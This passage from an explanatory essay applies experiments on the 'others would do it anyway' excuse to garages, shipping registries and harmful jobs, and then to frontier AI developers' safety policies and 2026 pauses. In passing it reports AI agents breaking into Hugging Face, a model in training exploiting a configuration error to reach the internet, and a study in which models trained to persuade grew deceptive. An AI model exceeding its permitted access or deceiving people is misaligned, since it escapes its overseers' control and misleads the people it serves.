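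Bennett and colleagues found that the pass rate rose by 0.089 percentage points with each additional facility within 0.2 miles, controlling for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this increase means that roughly one in 80 failures became a pass. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a rival nearby. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect.

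To check that garages were cheating, Bennett and colleagues used a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several of its self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have at most one, which made newer cars harder to pass dishonestly.

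| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional nearby facility |
|---|---|
| All | +0.089 points |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.254 points |
| Newer cars | about zero |
| At established facilities | +0.073 points |
| At facilities open for a year or less | +0.293 points |

The difference between older and newer cars is strong evidence of cheating, because honest garages would have no reason to respond to rivals only when the test was easy to manipulate.

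Bennett and colleagues nevertheless warn that they cannot definitively interpret their results as causal, because garages choose where to open. They also looked at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, and so had no customers to lose. The estimates imply that pass rates there fell by about 0.8 points for each additional facility nearby, although they should have stayed level if competition were all that mattered. Areas with many garages therefore seem to differ in some other way as well.

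An additional rival strengthens the replacement excuse by raising r, the chance that another garage will pass the car. It also raises m, the business that a garage keeps by passing the car itself. Comparing new and established garages helps to separate these effects. With the same number of rivals, both should be about equally replaceable, but new garages responded four times as strongly to an additional rival. They needed customers more urgently, and 40 percent stopped testing within a year. Fear of losing business therefore probably explains at least part of the cheating. The records don't show whether owners also told themselves that the car would pass elsewhere.

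Competition may have a similar effect on manufacturers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study by Chopra and others that links fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each firm's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

However, in a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. For example, a garage that specialises in vintage cars competes less with the garage next door. An emotional response would correspond to a high D in the decision rule.

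### Ships that change their flag

Every merchant ship must follow the safety, labour and environmental law of the country whose flag it flies. Some countries sell the right to fly their flag to foreign owners without checking that the ships meet international standards. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, reports that these "flags of convenience" covered 19.6 percent of the world's containership tonnage in 1980 and 82.3 percent in 2019. For the whole merchant fleet, the share rose from 42.2 to 75.4 percent, or from 30.4 to 55.1 percent counting only the countries on a trade union's list.

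A country could argue that if it tightened its rules, ships would move to another flag, and this is plausible because owners can switch easily. Ziegler and colleagues cite Vuillemey as evidence that countries relax their rules to attract ships. However, his main tests examine owners' decisions, so they show that owners take advantage of lax rules, but not why registries have them.

Vuillemey followed 1,715 large ships from construction to the end of their working lives. Even for the same ship and owner, the use of flags of convenience was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990. Owners were more likely to switch to these flags when freight rates were low, a result that was significant in three of four analyses. This fits Shleifer's argument that competition makes good conduct hard to afford.

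He also found that owners who had just lost a ship at sea were more likely to move their other ships to a flag of convenience within three months. He attributes this to a sudden shortage of money. The result is marginally significant and disappears under the broader definition of these flags. Owners may also have wanted to avoid scrutiny after an accident, since such flags can hide who owns a ship.

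Countries can still inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and detain those with serious defects. Twenty-six European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections and share the results. A lax registry can't undo a detention, so shipowners can replace a flag more easily than a port.

### Who takes harmful work?

When someone turns down a job at a tobacco company, another applicant usually takes it, so workers who cared only about consequences would have little reason to demand higher pay for such a job. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) found that work people consider immoral pays more, using administrative wage data and a laboratory experiment. The experiment shows that immorality itself can raise wages, which the wage data alone could not establish because these jobs may also be more stressful or belong to more profitable industries.

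People who minded immoral acts least were more likely to take immoral work in the laboratory and were less put off by real firms and industries with a bad reputation. Schneider and colleagues attribute these patterns to a wish not to be involved in immoral work, which corresponds to D in the decision rule.

In Ziegler and colleagues' FULL market, by contrast, most people's D must have been very small. Perhaps people accept the replacement excuse for a single cheap trade but not for a job that takes up most of their week and their friends know about. The size of the harm could also matter. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

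The wage premium also weakens the claim that refusing a job achieves nothing. If enough people refuse, an employer has to pay more to fill the post, which makes some harmful business unprofitable. One person's refusal has only a small effect, but that effect remains even if somebody else takes the job.

Someone who refuses a job may be replaced by a person who does more harm in it. Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) warned when they registered their study that society may suffer if the least scrupulous people end up in jobs where they can do damage. This resembles market selection in the laboratory. The risk also gives scrupulous people a new excuse for taking such a job, because they can say that someone worse would otherwise have it. That excuse is sound only if they would behave better in the job themselves.

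### What a field test of the excuse would need

People also use the replacement excuse outside the laboratory. Ziegler and colleagues mention that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 argued that if Britain stopped supplying arms, another country would supply them instead. But we can't tell from such statements whether the speaker would have decided differently without the excuse.

To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary how replaceable people are in a real job or market. None of the studies of garages, ships or wages did this. Danzer and Holzmann came close by studying real purchases, but they varied only the text that people read.

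A temporary employment agency that already recruits people to sell an overpriced but legal insurance policy by telephone could run a suitable test. It could truthfully tell some applicants that a shift they decline will go to the next person on a waiting list, and others that the shift will stay empty. The pay and the likely harm per shift would be the same for both groups, so if more applicants accepted when someone else was waiting, replaceability would be the cause.

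A waiting list also suggests that other people consider the job acceptable. To separate this effect from that of being replaceable, the agency could tell a third group of applicants that many people want such shifts, but that any shift an applicant declines will stay empty. Researchers should ask all applicants how likely they think it is that someone would replace them, and pay them for accurate answers. The advertisement shouldn't mention the product, because if it did, the people who object most would never apply.

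For such a test to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Falk and colleagues' mouse groups, the agency would need about 325 applicants in each group. To detect a difference of five percentage points, it would need about 2,100 in each.

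## What the experiments can say about AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, warn that these systems could cause catastrophes, yet they keep building better ones. They justify this partly by saying that others would build them anyway. Experimenters cannot randomly assign which of these companies have rivals, so the laboratory findings apply only as far as the companies' situation resembles that of the participants.

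### The argument in the companies' own words

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was founded on the thinking that many actors can build powerful AI, so a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company.

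The mouse seller's excuse is that his refusal would make no difference. Amodei goes further, arguing that staying out would make things worse. He also says that a careful company can improve its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

Similar reasoning appears in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the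 overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

Anthropic made a bigger change. In its first policy, from 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend partly on competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

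OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Its position would then resemble that of people in Falk and colleagues' sequential groups who saw that the donation was already lost. Anthropic dropped its pledge because it expected to face such rivals, though it conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". A company that wants to continue has a motive to expect the worst of its competitors, and a forecast is easier to distort than an observation.

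Anthropic has since added some checks. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given the risk that other systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it did to encourage regulation. It says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its formal commitments don't cover.

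### What the companies held back in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had since paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its coming model Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

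A second pause followed in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

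Staff at frontier companies had published an open letter on pacing in July, and Amodei took up the idea in his essay of 12 September. He called for independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support.

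On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

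If the replacement excuse alone determined what companies do, none of this would have happened, because each company could have pointed to the others and carried on. But a pause is strong evidence of restraint only if pausing hurts the company. OpenAI stopped training after its own failures, when continuing could have lost it customers or brought in regulators. In the decision rule, such risks lower the gain, m, even if nobody's concern for victims has changed.

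Anthropic said that no incident had caused its delay, but outsiders cannot check how long the delay was because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although an index change that day may explain part of this.

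The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly released the GPT-6.2 versions of its models in November while holding back others.

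Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei, who is hardly a neutral witness, says the delay probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a real loss while rivals were free to continue, at a time when its new policy no longer required it to pause regardless of what they did.

Critics also say Anthropic could gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would burden newcomers more than established companies. These motives make it hard to infer much about conscience from the events of 2026, though people can profit from a precaution and still believe in it.

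### Laboratory and company compared

The table compares the typical experiment with a frontier company. The fourth column shows how each difference probably affects the temptation to use the replacement excuse.

| Feature | Experiments | AI companies | Pull of the excuse | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually cents to tens of euros | Billions of dollars and possibly many lives | Could go either way | Low |
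| Certainty of harm | Usually known in advance | Disputed | Stronger | Moderate |
| Number of rivals | Up to nine others who can step in at once | A few, often months apart | Weaker | Moderate |
| Repeated decisions | Usually ten or fewer, on one day | Years of training runs and releases | Stronger, unless rivals learn to cooperate | Low |
| Group deliberation | Mostly silent individual choices | Executives, advisory groups and boards | Probably weaker | Low |
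| Self-selected staff | Random assignment to treatments | People who chose to build AI | Stronger | Moderate |
| Public scrutiny | Mostly anonymous | Press, investors and governments | Weaker | Low |
| Clarity of norms | Most people condemn the act | People disagree about whether it is wrong | Probably stronger | Low |

Larger stakes raise both the gain and the harm, and they also change who the victims are. Mouse traders risked nothing themselves, but a developer who causes a global catastrophe also harms himself and his family. Self-interest should therefore make him more careful than the laboratory results suggest, if he believes in the danger.

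Uncertainty about the harm gives AI developers an excuse. In an experiment by Dana and colleagues, participants behaved more selfishly when they could avoid finding out how their choice affected someone else. Developers don't need to avoid information, because experts disagree and they can choose whom to believe. They can then combine two excuses, that the harm probably won't happen and that someone else would cause it anyway.

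The small number of frontier companies is the best reason to expect a weaker effect. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, traders made fewer harmful trades when each trader's capacity was limited. A rival laboratory needs chips, data centres and experienced researchers before it can take a leader's place.

A few companies that compete year after year can also reward one another's restraint. Talking helps, as in Harbring and Irlenbusch's tournaments, where messages between players reduced sabotage. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, so the companies cannot simply agree to slow down.

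Deliberation inside a company could strengthen or weaken moral restraint. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people involved may raise objections that a single decision-maker would have missed, but each may also feel that someone else is responsible. The experiments with groups and teams had mixed results and did not include managers or shareholders.

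Staff selection probably strengthens the excuse, because people who reject it have a reason to leave, and those who remain are more likely to accept the case for building AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Another employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and criticised the companies for spending too little on safety. But Anthropic's reputation for safety also attracts applicants, so its staff may care more than most about the harm and still accept the argument that a careful company should take part.

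Researchers could ask employees separately how likely they think it is that someone equally skilled would fill their post and that a rival would do their company's work. The answers can differ, because an engineer may be easy to replace even if the company is not.

Kirchler and colleagues found that making choices visible had no measurable effect on traders in an auction, even though scrutiny should discourage bad conduct. Norms are even harder to compare between the experiments and AI development, because most participants condemned cancelling a vaccine donation, while many people admire AI developers for what they build. Bartling and Özdemir cautiously suggest that a clear norm limits the replacement excuse. If so, norms do less to limit it among AI developers.

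### When the replacement is not the same

The table does not include the largest difference between the experiments and AI companies. In the experiments, a replacement usually did exactly the same harm immediately. A rival AI company may arrive months later with a safer or more dangerous system, or it may respond to a pause by pausing too.

If an AI company stops building, its rivals may not replace all of the harm it would have caused. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8 percent, so stopping removes almost all of that company's 2 points of risk.

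"Others are building it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse than "others will do my share of the harm". The second holds only if the remaining companies take greater risks because one has stopped, for instance by serving its customers with less careful models. A marginal risk analysis can obscure this difference, because one company's share of the total harm may look small when the total is very large, even though stopping would prevent nearly as much harm as if the company had no rivals. Anthropic recognises the problem to some extent in its policy, where it promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

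The decision rule from the beginning, m > a(1 − r)H + D, can include these possibilities if we add two quantities:

m > a[1 − r(1 − q)k]H + D

Here r is still the chance that a rival would take the company's place if the company's refusal doesn't change the rival's mind, and q is the chance that it does. The harm the rival would do, as a proportion of the harm the company would do by going ahead now, is k. It is lower if the rival is more careful, or if the rival arrives later and other people use the extra time to prepare. Setting q = 0 and k = 1 gives the original rule.

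For example, a developer might gain 10 by going ahead, count the harm as a loss of 25 and have an 80 percent chance of being replaced if she declines. For simplicity, she has no aversion to doing the act herself, so D is zero.

| If she refuses, the rival ... | k | q | Right-hand side | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does the same harm at once | 1 | 0 | 5 | Goes ahead |
| comes later, when better defences prevent 30 percent of the harm | 0.7 | 0 | 11 | Refuses |
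| is twice as careful | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | Refuses |
| is less careful | 1.4 | 0 | −3 | Goes ahead |
| is less careful, but has an even chance of pausing too | 1.4 | 0.5 | 11 | Refuses |

In the second row, for example, the right-hand side is 25 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), or 11. Her gain, her values and the 80 percent are the same in every row, yet her choice changes three times. The number in the fourth row is negative because her refusal would increase the expected harm, so she should go ahead even at a small loss. Amodei describes this situation when he says a careful company can reduce the overall risk.

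The result also depends heavily on her guesses. If the rival won't pause, she refuses when k is below 0.75 and goes ahead when it is above. Nobody can measure a competitor's future carefulness that precisely, and she has 10 to gain from rounding up. Falk and colleagues checked their participants' beliefs against those of paid outsiders. An AI company's estimates could be checked in a similar way if the independent evaluators published their own view of how soon and how carefully a rival would take the company's place.

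### What a pause can buy

A company in the lead gets most of the value of a delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company that is three months ahead waits six weeks, it is still about seven weeks ahead, so nobody has replaced it. The replacement excuse can't justify rejecting a pause shorter than the company's lead, although the company may still lose money by pausing.

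If the company is in second place, its six-week pause doesn't delay the arrival of the most capable models, but it still stops the company from adding its own risk during those weeks and may set an example.

Anthropic's policy partly follows this reasoning. The company promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This binds Anthropic when it is most clearly pivotal, but Anthropic judges its own lead and can escape the commitment by concluding that a rival is close behind.

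Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead over China would allow. In his view, a pause by one company or country gains too little time unless others join it.

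### Will rivals pause too?

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. In terms of the extended rule, he is trying to raise q. If the talks fail, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead so that it can pull other companies towards better safety practices, but that its lead also gives them a reason to move faster. If he is right, going ahead creates some of the competition that makes refusal look pointless. Neither version of the decision rule includes this possibility.

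Events in 2026 provide some evidence that companies respond to one another's promises. Altman matched the commitment to independent evaluators within days. There is much less evidence that one company's pause has caused another to pause. OpenAI paused training after its own incidents, and its leaders answered Anthropic's delay in November with a proposal. Governments were less receptive at first. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China later took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

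Riehm and colleagues' vaccine market showed how refusals can spread when many people will refuse once about half of the others do. One of Anthropic's commitments to match competitors' safety has a stricter condition. It applies only if there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety. If each of five rivals has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. A single company that fails to meet it releases Anthropic from this commitment, much as one selfish member could kill all the mice in a group.

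A race game with human participants could test some of this. Groups of four might compete for a prize, and each step forward would carry a small risk of cancelling a large donation. In one treatment, a rival could take a waiting player's place immediately, while in another the rival would need several rounds to catch up. Researchers could also vary how much damage the rival would do and let players see who had paused. If people stop using the replacement excuse when replacement is slow, results from markets with instant replacement would exaggerate the problem for AI companies.

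### Competition between models

Some researchers study competition between AI models rather than between the companies that make them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. As the models became more successful, they also became more deceptive.

This study is closer to the research on cheating in contests than to the research on the replacement excuse. The training rewarded whatever persuaded the audience, so deception could spread without any model reasoning that a rival would deceive people anyway. The study is also not evidence about developers' morals, because managers who hate deception might still sell a deceptive model if they test it badly, and managers who rely on the replacement excuse might sell an honest one. For developers, the study is mainly a warning about what commercial training can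 produce.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The case for applying the experiments to AI developers is that the effect appears in many different situations, from markets to groups that traded nothing. In Ziegler and colleagues' market, even most of the more scrupulous traders gave in, so a company can't rely on having hired conscientious people. Many of them may do harm if they become convinced that a rival will do the same harm anyway.

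AI companies also state this reasoning themselves. Anthropic weakened a pledge and cited its competitors' conduct as the reason. As in the mouse groups, each company that acts on the excuse makes it truer for the others. Amodei seems to accept part of this diagnosis, since he now argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. A law that binds every company would lower r for all of them at once.

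The case against applying these results to AI developers is that the experiments leave out what the companies and their critics disagree about. In the experiments, nobody doubted that a cancelled donation was a loss, or that the loss was the same whichever trader caused it. Anthropic claims that its participation makes AI safer, which a market for vaccine donations can't test. If the claim is true, going ahead is the right choice for someone who cares about the consequences, and it would be wrong to call it moral erosion. If it is false, the company may be doing serious harm with a clear conscience.

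The size of the effect is even harder to apply to AI developers. Huber and colleagues' 45 designs gave very different results even though the participants came from a single pool, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars differs from those online games much more than the games differ from one another. The experiments justify asking a developer for evidence whenever it says that a rival would take its place, but they can't be used to estimate the probability that it will refuse to pause.
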